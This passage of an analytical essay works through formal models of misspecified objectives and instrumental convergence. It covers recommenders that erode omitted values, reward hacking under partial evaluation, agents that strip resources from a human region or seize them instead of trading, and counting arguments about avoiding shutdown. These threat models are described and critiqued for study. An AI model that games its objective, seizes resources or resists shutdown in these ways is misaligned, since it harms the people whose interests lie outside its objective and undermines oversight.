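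The penalty greatly reduced the shift caused by the long-term recommender, but it also reduced the recommender's engagement by about 30%. The recommender's high total engagement is less impressive than it looks, because it was trained to maximise that total. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they caution that real preferences probably change in more complex ways.

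A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. They then trained the long-term recommenders on this model's simulated users. The resulting recommender had a true total of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. These ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimate for the one that shifted preferences more was over twice its true total. A company that used such estimates to decide whether a recommender was acceptable could therefore badly underestimate the harm.

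The two baselines also differ in this experiment. With a random recommender, users' preferences drifted away from 130°, towards the region opposite the one where the trained recommenders pushed them. A recommender that held everyone at their initial preferences would therefore prevent changes that would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that actively keeps people's preferences static, which is why they combined both baselines with current engagement.

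## A content recommender with a fixed budget of attention

The recommenders in the last two experiments changed people's preferences. A recommender can also damage something outside its objective by using up resources that thing needs. Different purposes compete for a user's attention and the space on a page, as milk production and fertility compete for a dairy cow's energy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model to find out when such competition makes an incomplete objective harmful.

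In the model, a state of the world is a list of attributes s₁, …, s_L, all of which people value.

- True utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C also rises whenever any attribute rises, so having more of one attribute leaves less room for the rest.
- Each attribute has a floor, a value below which it cannot fall.
- The objective depends on only some of the attributes, and rises whenever any of those rises.
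- The optimiser moves through feasible states without jumps, and its score eventually gets as close as possible to the highest feasible score. Nothing else is known about its route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender with four attributes: ad revenue r, engagement quality q, content diversity d and community well-being w. True utility is the total r + q + d + w, and the limit on attention and space is

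r² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100.

Because the attributes are squared, each further point uses more of the budget than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 takes 3 units, and raising it from 7 to 8 takes 15. The designers choose the objective r + q because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure.

Suppose every floor is zero and the recommender starts at (1, 7, 5, 5), which uses the whole budget and has a total utility of 18. If it had to keep diversity and well-being at 5, it would have 50 units left for revenue and quality. Its best option would be to split them equally, which gives (5, 5, 5, 5) and a total of 20. Without that restriction, it can spend all 100 units on revenue and quality, which gives about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) and a total of 14.14.

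An unrestricted recommender might pass through the better state on its way to the worse one:

| State (r, q, d, w) | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 7, 5, 5) | 8 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.48 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The last step adds only 0.14 to the objective but removes the remaining 2 points of diversity and well-being. Anyone who judged the objective by its early results would have approved of it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's run of the example, utility also rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective includes.

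### Why the omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any number of attributes. If the process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum.

Suppose the recommender settled in a state where diversity was still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would free some of the budget, because C rises with every attribute. The recommender could raise its score by spending the freed budget on revenue. So the state didn't have the highest feasible score, which contradicts the assumption that the recommender eventually reaches that score.

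This argument does not depend on the size of the budget. With 400 units instead of 100, the recommender would end at (14.14, 14.14, 0, 0). In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) similarly conclude that when AI agents maximise a reward under a budget, a bigger budget scales up the outputs a designer can obtain but does not change their possible proportions.

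Theorem 1 doesn't imply that the final state is bad. Neth gives an example with two features, where x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the objective is y. The optimiser reduces x to its minimum, which people would also choose, since a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the budget. Neth also points out that the theorem requires no assumption about how true utility depends on the features. It therefore also applies to an omitted feature that people dislike, and minimising that feature would be a benefit.

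### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 concerns how bad the result can get. It assumes, ignoring the floors, that for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u (those with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u) is compact. Here that means the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will therefore eventually reach a state that is infeasible or has utility below u.

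Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee of unlimited harm. For every incomplete objective, every omitted attribute and every utility level u, the floor for that attribute can be set low enough that optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below.

The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest score on the objective. If the omitted attribute can fall further than it has in that state, lowering it allows a named attribute to increase, which raises the score above that of every state with utility of at least u. An optimiser that approaches the top score must therefore eventually stay in states with utility below u.

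Another of Neth's examples shows why the floor matters. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with true utility x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If neither can fall below zero, maximising happiness alone leads to about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. If the floor for beauty were −10, the same objective would lead to about (4.32, −10), with a utility of −5.68, because beauty would fall by 10 points while happiness rose by only 0.07.

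Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong as an account of when proxies fail. It doesn't guarantee a loss, because with the floors at zero the condition holds, yet a process that starts at (2, 2) raises utility from 4 to 4.25. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If true utility were an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1, compactness would fail, but the optimiser would still go to the same corner and people starting from (3, 3) would still lose. Neth prefers to start from the idea that the best feasible state doesn't have every omitted feature at its minimum. That seems a better way to identify a missed optimum, but whether people end up worse off than before depends on where they started.

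Proposition 1 of the paper gives a more intuitive set of conditions that are enough for compactness. It uses the *sensitivity* of an attribute,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of budget spent on that attribute. In the recommender this equals 1/(2sᵢ), or 0.5 for revenue at 1 and 0.07 for quality at 7. Compactness holds if:

- U and C are separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece;
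- no attribute's sensitivity rises as the attribute grows, and every sensitivity tends to zero;
- an extra point of any attribute always uses at least some fixed minimum amount of the budget.

Trading diversity for revenue has diminishing returns. It may be worthwhile at first, but each additional unit of budget devoted to revenue adds less value, so the trade eventually does harm.

The recommender doesn't quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. A square grows in both directions from zero, so a diversity of −10 would use as much of the budget as a diversity of 10. Even with very low floors, then, the recommender would stop at zero diversity and zero well-being, with a total of 14.14. The example illustrates Theorem 1 well, but its losses are limited.

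### Holding attributes fixed, or changing the objective in time

The state (5, 5, 5, 5) came from preventing the recommender from changing diversity and well-being. Proposition 2 generalises this to the case where the objective is the true utility function with the omitted attributes set to their starting values. If the optimiser keeps those attributes at those values, the objective equals true utility in every state the optimiser can reach, so raising one raises the other.

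Requiring the optimiser to leave other attributes unchanged prevents harm to them, but it can also prevent improvement. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), which totals 16, a recommender that must leave diversity and well-being unchanged has 2 units to divide between revenue and quality, and they are already divided in the best way. In practice, someone would also have to make the optimiser preserve many attributes that nobody has listed. Impact penalties are an attempt to approximate this by discouraging change in general.

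Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy lets people change the objective or switch the optimiser off at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the optimiser may take any action that raises its score, because it could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3).

They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which doesn't waste resources. It never moves to a state if some other feasible state has at least as high a score and keeps every attribute at least as close to its starting value, with at least one closer. An efficient recommender may still cut diversity, but only as far as this helps raise its score.

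By Theorem 3, the objective for such a robot should include the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state and treat the others as fixed at their current values. Near that state, any efficient move that raises the score also raises true utility, because it moves budget from attributes where a unit is worth less to attributes where a unit is worth more.

At (1, 7, 5, 5), revenue has the highest sensitivity, so the designers could safely begin with an objective that includes only revenue. If the recommender cuts diversity from 5 to 4, it frees 9 units, revenue rises from 1 to 3.16, and the total rises from 18 to 19.16. If it cuts diversity to zero, revenue reaches 5.10 but the total falls to 17.10. The designers therefore have to change the objective before diversity reaches zero. Their original choice of revenue and quality does not satisfy the theorem, because quality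 has the lowest sensitivity of the four.

The designers can repeat this as sensitivities change, provided the optimiser moves slowly compared with their reactions and doesn't interfere with their updates. If the optimiser also holds the omitted attributes fixed, then naming the most and least sensitive attributes at each stage leads to the best feasible state (Proposition 5, which assumes diminishing returns). From (1, 1, 7, 7), the designers could name revenue and diversity to reach (5, 1, 5, 7), then quality and well-being to reach (5, 5, 5, 5). But to choose each objective, they must know how much they value every attribute at that moment, including the ones they found too hard to measure.

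### The shadow price of attention

The pressure on an optimiser to reduce an omitted attribute depends on how much the freed budget would raise its objective. The *shadow price* of a constraint is the rate at which the best achievable objective rises as the constraint loosens. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) derives it from the conditions for an optimum. At the optimum, an extra unit of budget must add the same amount, the shadow price, to the objective whichever named attribute receives it, since otherwise moving budget between these attributes would raise the objective.

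When diversity and well-being are both at 5, the recommender has 50 units for revenue and quality, and its best score is 10. With 51 units, the best score would be 10.10, so the shadow price is about 0.1. Lowering diversity slightly from 5 frees about 10 units per point. Each point of diversity therefore costs the objective about 10 × 0.1 = 1 point at the margin. In general,

pressure to reduce an attribute = shadow price × budget freed per point of reduction.

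The pressure on an omitted attribute s_k is μ × ∂C/∂s_k, where μ is the shadow price. In the recommender, the pressure to reduce diversity weakens as diversity falls, because each further point given up frees less budget, but it stays above zero until diversity reaches its floor.

The formula shows that Theorem 1 depends on two assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute draws on the same constraint, so ∂C/∂s_k can't be zero or negative. They also assume that the objective always rises with more of the named attributes, so the optimiser can always use extra budget. The shared constraint matters most, because it links the objective to attributes that may otherwise be unrelated to it. Four changes to the model show what happens when these assumptions fail.

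Suppose revenue and quality share a budget of 50 units, while diversity and well-being share a separate 50, and the recommender can't transfer units between the two. Cutting diversity then frees nothing that revenue can use, so there is no pressure to cut it. This holds only if the budgets are completely separate. Suppose diversity also draws very slightly on the first budget, so that r² + q² + 0.01d² ≤ 50. A diversity of 5 then uses a quarter of a unit, and removing all the diversity would raise the best score from 9.975 to 10. Keeping diversity lowers the score very little, but an optimiser that always picks the highest score will still remove it.

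The pressure vanishes when the recommender can fully satisfy its objective with budget to spare. If it gets full marks once revenue and quality both reach 4, it needs only 32 units, and extra budget doesn't improve its score. If full marks require 8 for each, which would take 128 units, it can't satisfy the objective and still ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). Noise can restore the pressure even when the target is modest, as with the widget maker that built spare capacity to make sure it produced its 15 widgets.

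An attribute that the objective omits can help the ones it names. For example, happier users may stay longer, which increases the attention budget. Suppose the budget is 40 units plus 12 for every point of well-being, which still comes to 100 at the starting state. A well-being level of w then adds 12w units and uses w². The difference, 12w − w², is largest at w = 6, so the recommender now raises well-being from 5 to 6 instead of lowering it. Diversity still falls to zero, and well-being stops far short of the 10.4 that would give the highest total utility. If the help is weaker, with a budget of 80 plus 4 for every point, well-being falls from 5 to 2, where the downward pressure disappears before well-being reaches its floor.

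Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan model similar links between the characteristics of an AI system's output. Their example is an agent that can't avoid hallucinations without getting worse in other respects. A link like this could lead an optimiser to increase something harmful that its objective doesn't include.

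A constraint is slack if the optimiser doesn't use all of it, and the shadow price of a slack constraint is zero. If the budget is the only constraint and the objective can always be increased, the optimiser eventually uses up the slack. From (3, 3, 3, 3), which uses 36 units, the recommender can raise revenue and quality to 6.4 each before it has to take budget from the other attributes. The slack lasts only if something else limits the recommender first. Suppose the page layout limits revenue and quality to 5 each and the budget is 120. Revenue and quality then use only 50 units, so diversity and well-being can keep their 50. But if a new layout raises both limits to 7, revenue and quality will use 98 units and leave only 22 for diversity and well-being. Lee warns more generally that a shadow price describes only small changes, and that a larger change may make a constraint matter that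 didn't before.

### Why a lack of pressure doesn't preserve anything

With separate budgets, the states (5, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 0, 0) have the same score, so the result depends on how the recommender searches. The same was true of the lake when the mill had its own electricity. Raising revenue may also affect diversity and well-being.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes the same kind of tie in language models. If training rewards only correctness, and a model can answer correctly with or without following the user's other instructions, both kinds of answer may be optimal. The model may then ignore the instructions because that is easier.

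An efficient robot, by contrast, is defined as one that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged whenever it can reach the same values of the named ones without changing them. With separate budgets, an efficient recommender would keep diversity and well-being at exactly 5. It would do this because of its aversion to needless change, which isn't part of the objective.

It can be hard to tell from results alone why an omitted behaviour disappeared. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) studies language agents that can call a tool while the user is still speaking. It reports that this anticipation collapsed under an objective that left it out, and concludes that a narrow objective "trades away behaviors it does not price". The shared-constraint model would predict this collapse if anticipation used up something the objective needed. But anticipation could also have decayed with no benefit to the objective,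 because nothing rewarded it.

### When the optimiser gives every attribute some weight

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser has no regard at all for the omitted attributes. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an AI agent that has partly absorbed its designer's preferences. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, but its evaluators check only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designer's real preferences, drives the agent. If wᵢ is the designer's weight on dimension i and rᵢ is the evaluators' weight, the agent acts as if its weights were

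λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for dimensions that the evaluators check, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ for the rest.

Wang and Huang prove that the unchecked dimensions get less effort than the designer would choose. The recommender is a special case if the effort spent on an attribute is its square. With true weights of 1 and evaluators who put a weight of 1 on revenue and quality, the results are:

| λ | Final state (r, q, d, w) | Total utility |
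|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 0.5 | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 18.97 |
| 0.9 | (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) | 15.48 |
| 1 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 |

An agent that gives the omitted attributes half their proper weight still leaves people slightly better off than at the start, when the total was 18. Wang and Huang compare the omitted attributes with their ideal levels, not their starting values, so their result doesn't imply that these attributes fall. With λ = 0.5 and a budget of 400 units, diversity and well-being would each rise from 5 to 6.32, below the ideal of 10. With λ = 1, both would still be zero.

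Wang and Huang acknowledge that unchecked dimensions can benefit from effort on related ones, for example when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. They argue, without a formal proof, that some underinvestment will remain unless the relation is perfect. In the example where well-being attracts attention, well-being rose but stayed below its ideal level, which is consistent with their argument.

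They also expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Evaluators who can check three dimensions per tool would cover at most 55% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 6% with 100.

A single overall score could cover everything at once if it responded correctly to every attribute, but achieving that may well take too many resources. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This isn't convincing, because the recommender's total utility is also a single number and maximising it gives the best possible state. Wang and Huang leave experimental tests of their predictions to future work.

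An objective that includes every attribute people value can still lead to a bad result if it weighs them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers objectives that rise with all of these attributes but may trade them off at different rates. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then any state where no attribute can be raised without lowering another can be reached by optimising some objective of this kind. For instance, a restaurant's AI agent might have an objective that rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

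In the recommender, an objective that gives revenue ten times the weight of each other attribute leads to about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), with a total of 12.81. That is worse than the 14.14 from leaving out diversity and well-being. The worst state that any such objective could select is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a total of 10. None could select (0, 0, 0, 0), because these objectives always score a state higher if one attribute rises and none falls. Cross and colleagues prove only that such harmful objectives exist. To estimate how often training would produce one, they would need a probability distribution over the objectives that training can produce, which their model doesn't include.

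## A region the agent does not care about: resources as the link between variables

A recommender that cuts diversity to make room for advertisements is dividing up a fixed budget. Other optimisers can enlarge their budget by collecting more from elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent of this kind and ask when it would leave alone a part of the world it doesn't care about.

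They wanted to formalise *instrumental convergence* mathematically, an idea that Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had defended informally. Some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with many goals, so agents with very different goals would probably all pursue them. On this view, an AI system that wants only paperclips has a reason to take matter and energy that people are using, even if it is not hostile to people.

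### Separate regions, one pool of resources

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each step the agent chooses an action aᵢ for every region i, and the region's next state depends only on its present state sᵢ and on that action:

sᵢ′ = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ).

The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe, and it is a sum with one term for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

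Both the physics and the utility are therefore separable. Events in one region never directly change another, and the state of one region never affects how much the agent values the state of another.

Resources are the only connection between the regions. The agent has a pool of them, which it divides among the regions at each step. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action returns some resources to the pool, which may be more or fewer than it used. Resources include energy, raw materials, machines and techniques. The agent may need certain resources, such as spacecraft, to affect some regions at all. It chooses a strategy with the highest utility among those its resources allow.

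The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. Suppose the mill's manager cares only about output, and there is a wood across the lake. In the model, the wood is a region he is indifferent to, and it can affect the mill only by supplying timber.

### Free lunches and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares classify what an agent does in a region by the resources it gets back.

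- A *null action* returns nothing beyond what the agent put in.
- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least what the agent put in, and at least one action returns something extra.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

Gathering fallen branches by hand is a free lunch. Felling trees with a saw is a cheap lunch, because the manager still has the saw afterwards, as well as the timber. Felling the trees is *compatible* with his plans for the mill if the mill doesn't need the saw at the time.

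Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain cheap lunches as actions that eventually return the resources they use, such as making solar panels that generate the energy used to make them. Their formal definition is narrower because it requires every step to return what went into it. Panels that take a year to generate that energy therefore qualify only if a single step lasts at least a year.

By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to a region, and the region offers a cheap lunch compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. Adding the lunch takes nothing away from the other regions, and the agent is indifferent to this one, so its utility stays the same. The manager might therefore fell trees he has no use for, depending on how he chooses between equally good plans.

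Theorem 2 implies that he has a reason to fell them. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for some plan b elsewhere, and that U(b) is greater than u. If the agent is indifferent to region i, *every* optimal strategy includes a non-null action in that region.

Suppose the mill can produce 6 units without timber from the wood and 9 with it. Let c be the constant value the manager gives the wood, whatever its state. He can fell trees and use the timber, because the saw is idle and the larger output requires nothing else, so he can achieve a total of 9 + c. A strategy with only null actions in the wood brings no timber to the mill. He could carry out the rest of that strategy even if the wood didn't exist, so its total is at most 6 + c and it can't be optimal.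 The general proof is the same, with U(b) in place of 9 and u in place of 6.

Theorem 3 allows the agent to care about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the values it gives to the region's best and worst states. The conclusion still holds if

U(b) > u + Δ.

At worst, taking the resources ruins a region that the agent could otherwise have made perfect, and the agent loses Δ. If the manager's Δ for the wood is 2, he will take timber from it, since 9 is more than 6 + 2. If Δ is 4, the theorem no longer applies, but he may still fell some trees if thinning the wood does little harm by his standards.

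### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or vice versa. In each step it can burn one cell and change one cell per region. Its utility is the weighted number of 1s at the end, with each 1 in region i having weight wᵢ.

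One example has two regions, A and H, with four cells each. Region A starts as 0100, and region H, where people live, starts as 1111. The agent starts with no energy and gives a weight of 1 to region A and 0 to region H.

If the agent leaves H alone, it can reach a utility of at most 2, by burning one of A's 0s and using the energy to turn another into a 1. If it burns three cells in H, it can turn all three of A's 0s into 1s, for a utility of 4. Every optimal strategy therefore burns at least three of H's cells. The fourth would yield energy that the agent can't use, so burning it gives the same utility as leaving it unburned, as in Theorem 1. More generally, if the agent cares about every region except H, and those regions start with at least m 0s between them, every optimal strategy burns all of H's cells or all but one.

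H's state, like the neutral gene's, doesn't itself affect the agent's success. But the gene's possible rises and falls balanced out, while burning only destroys, so people in H can't expect things to stay the same on average.

Now suppose the agent gives each 1 in H a weight of w. Its best options are:

| Cells burned in H | Final 1s in A | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 4w |
| 1 | 3 | 3 + 3w |
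| 3 | 4 | 4 + w |

The agent burns three cells if w is below 0.5, one if w is between 0.5 and 1, and none if w is above 1. Theorem 3 guarantees interference only when w is below 0.5, because Δ is 4w and 4 must exceed 2 + 4w. The agent still burns a cell when w is between 0.5 and 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Even a little concern for H can therefore preserve much of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. With a weight of 0.6, the agent spares three of H's four cells because the last gain in A would use up too many of them. But the outcome depends on H's weight relative to A's. If each 1 in A counted for 10 instead of 1, H would need a weight above 10 to stay intact.

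Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent doesn't leave H alone, whatever its values. If the weight is low, it burns H for energy, and if the weight is high, it fills H with as many 1s as it can. People who wanted the pattern 1010 would lose it either way. The conclusion is slightly too strong, since an agent with a weight above 1 leaves 1111 as it is, but only because H is already in the state the agent likes best.

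### When the agent takes nothing

The theorems also show what must be true if an optimal agent takes no resources from a region. Perhaps nothing there yields a net gain, because the wood is too remote or the mill needs the saw all day. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, states that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions to which they are indifferent, provided that the resources are worth more than what it takes to extract them.

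Taking resources from the region may also gain the agent nothing it can use. For example, if a sawmill already has all the timber it can process, more timber won't raise its output. This protects the region only weakly, because the agent would do equally well if it took the timber anyway. The protection also lasts only until somebody invents a new use for timber.

In the remaining case, the agent values the region more than what it would gain by using the region's resources. It then has reason to protect whatever it values, which may not be what the people there value. A manager who cared about the number of oaks would spare the oaks but might fell every beech to make room for more oaks.

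None of these conditions guarantees that the region stays as it was. A manager may find it worthwhile to pay for a rare timber with money he never gets back, even though this is not a cheap lunch. Null actions can also do damage. Burning down the wood for no gain is a null action, and an indifferent agent has no reason to avoid it. The model also leaves out effects such as smoke from the mill drifting over the wood, because its regions affect each other only through the agent's resources.

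A non-null action may be harmless, such as gathering fallen branches or buying timber from the wood's owners. Theorem 2 implies that the agent will take something useful from the region, but it does not determine how much the agent takes or what condition it leaves the region in. The damage in the Bit Universe comes from the extra assumption that destroying a cell is the only way to get energy.

### Are there enough resources elsewhere?

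The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that energy on Earth is still useful to an agent even when there is plenty elsewhere. An agent that builds solar panels in the asteroid belt can still strip the Earth, unless doing so would use more resources than it yielded, which they doubt. By their figures, each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and its living matter holds roughly 10⁸ joules. The living matter therefore holds only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so over time the agent would get far more energy from the sunlight falling on the land.

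Their reply assumes that the agent can always use more resources. Abundance protects people only if the resources elsewhere are enough for everything the agent wants to do. Suppose the Bit Universe also has a barren region G, with four cells and a weight of 0. The agent needs three units of energy to fill A with 1s, and can get them all from G, so it has no reason to touch H or to spare it. But if there is also another region that it values, with four 0s, it needs seven units in total. G supplies only four, so the agent has to burn at least three cells in H.

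Whether an agent gathers resources may also depend on whether it minds delay. In the model, utility depends only on the final state, so the agent loses nothing by spending a thousand steps collecting energy first. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would only delay the milk. An agent in a hurry may still harm bystanders, though, by taking whatever resources are nearest.

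### Trade or seizure

J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser expected intelligent machines to behave ethically, because trade and cooperation are also useful for many goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade, but only as long as it gains more by trade than by force. Suppose the mill's manager makes a net gain of 3 by buying timber. Seizing the whole wood would bring him timber worth 5, but fighting its owners would cost him 4, leaving a net gain of 1, so he buys. If better weapons cut the cost of fighting to 1, the net gain from seizure rises to 4 and he stops buying.

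They think it is reasonable to expect trade if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their warning is about an agent with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, such as the ability to cover the land with robotic laboratories without people being able to stop it.

The theorems don't favour seizure over trade, because both are non-null actions. Which one is better for the agent depends on the resources each uses, which the modeller has to specify. The model makes seizure look easier than it is, because the outcome of every action is certain, so an attack never fails unexpectedly, and because other agents appear only as predictable features of their regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the agent is more or less omniscient, and that their model can't show when a less capable system would start to behave this way.

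### Thorstad's objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that results like these give little support to the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. An agent won't necessarily pursue resources just because they would help it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that does pursue resources may still seek far fewer than it would need to disempower anyone.

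Theorems 1 and 2 don't surprise one critic, because he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. Theorem 3 is about trade-offs, and most people should sometimes move resources from one place to another. To predict a catastrophe, Benson-Tilsen and Soares would have to show that the agent is likely to find it worthwhile to drain so much from the human region that people never recover, which Theorem 3 doesn't address.

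Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But the theorems do show that an agent can have a reason to enter a region it has no interest in. The coffee beans illustrate the same point.

Thorstad also asks why the human region would have a low weight. Designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and they could easily give H a large one, so that the agent moved resources into H instead of out of it. That works if people want what the agent counts. If they want 1010 and the agent counts 1s, a larger weight only gives it a stronger incentive to produce 1111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assert that human preferences are too complicated for a match to be likely. Thorstad correctly points out that their theorems don't establish this. The disagreement is about how well designers can specify what people value, which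 the model takes as given.

He lists several simple ways to make an agent less willing to sacrifice one region for another. One is to put an upper limit on its utility. This isn't enough by itself, because the Bit Universe is finite and its agent's utility already has an upper limit. A limit protects H only if the agent can reach it without H's energy.

Thorstad also suggests estimating the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiplying the act's utility by γ. Suppose γ is 0.1 for burning H and 1 for leaving it alone. Burning three cells then has a weighted value of 0.4 and sparing them has a weighted value of 2, so the agent spares them. But if burning H made possible something worth 100, its weighted value would be 10 and the agent would burn it. Thorstad's alternative, which is to rule out any act whose γ is below some threshold, avoids this problem.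 Both methods need accurate estimates, because an agent that searches through many plans will tend to find those whose γ it has overestimated, just as the projects a funder scores highest tend to be ones it has overrated.

### How indifferent would a real agent be?

Thorstad's later paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) considers whether AI systems are likely to have goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe. Almost any system will be slightly misaligned, for instance by caring a little too much about green tea, but a catastrophe would require much worse misalignment. The agent might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, as an agent indifferent to the human region would, or it might value some other goal so much that feasible progress on it outweighed human disempowerment, as in Theorem 3.

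Thorstad finds little evidence for misalignment on that scale. The usual examples come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. He argues that language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do during a task.

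Gallow takes a more abstract approach, assuming that nothing is known about an agent's desires and treating them as if they were drawn at random. Gallow then asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards having more choices later, but no bias towards acquiring resources, surviving or improving one's own abilities. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping one's desires.

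This seems to contradict Benson-Tilsen and Soares, but the assumptions differ. In their model, a cheap lunch causes no lasting loss, and Theorem 2 assumes that the agent is indifferent to the region that supplies it. An agent with random desires about the whole world almost certainly cares about that region, and may be as likely to dislike what the lunch does there as to welcome it. Which assumption is better depends on the agent. A written objective, such as maximising a mill's output, leaves out nearly everything, so indifference to most of the world is normal. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing may have non-random preferences about almost anything.

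### Counting goals and counting options

Later theorems, beginning with work by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, don't use regions and instead compare how many goals favour each option. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good, which is a single state, or enter a room from which it can reach several other states. If we shuffle the rewards among all these states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour entering the room as favour shutting down, because the highest reward is more likely to land on one of several states than on the single shutdown state.

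Thorstad objects that the result depends on how the designer defines the states. If the designer replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave, the same counting argument implies that most goals favour Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, in the original shutdown case as well.

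Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is right about instrumental convergence without assuming regions or rules for producing resources. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. One position gives more power than another if it offers every option the other does and at least one more. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, because that position is never worse and is better for some goals. A compatible cheap lunch in a region the agent does not care about works in the same way, because it adds options elsewhere and removes none that matter to the agent.

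Real choices usually remove some options and add others, and then there may be no answer to which position gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict the choices of agents about whose goals almost nothing is known. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth will rule out the fourth, because it then gets a good outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise that outcome's probability to 1/2, because ruling out another would give it only a 1/3 chance.

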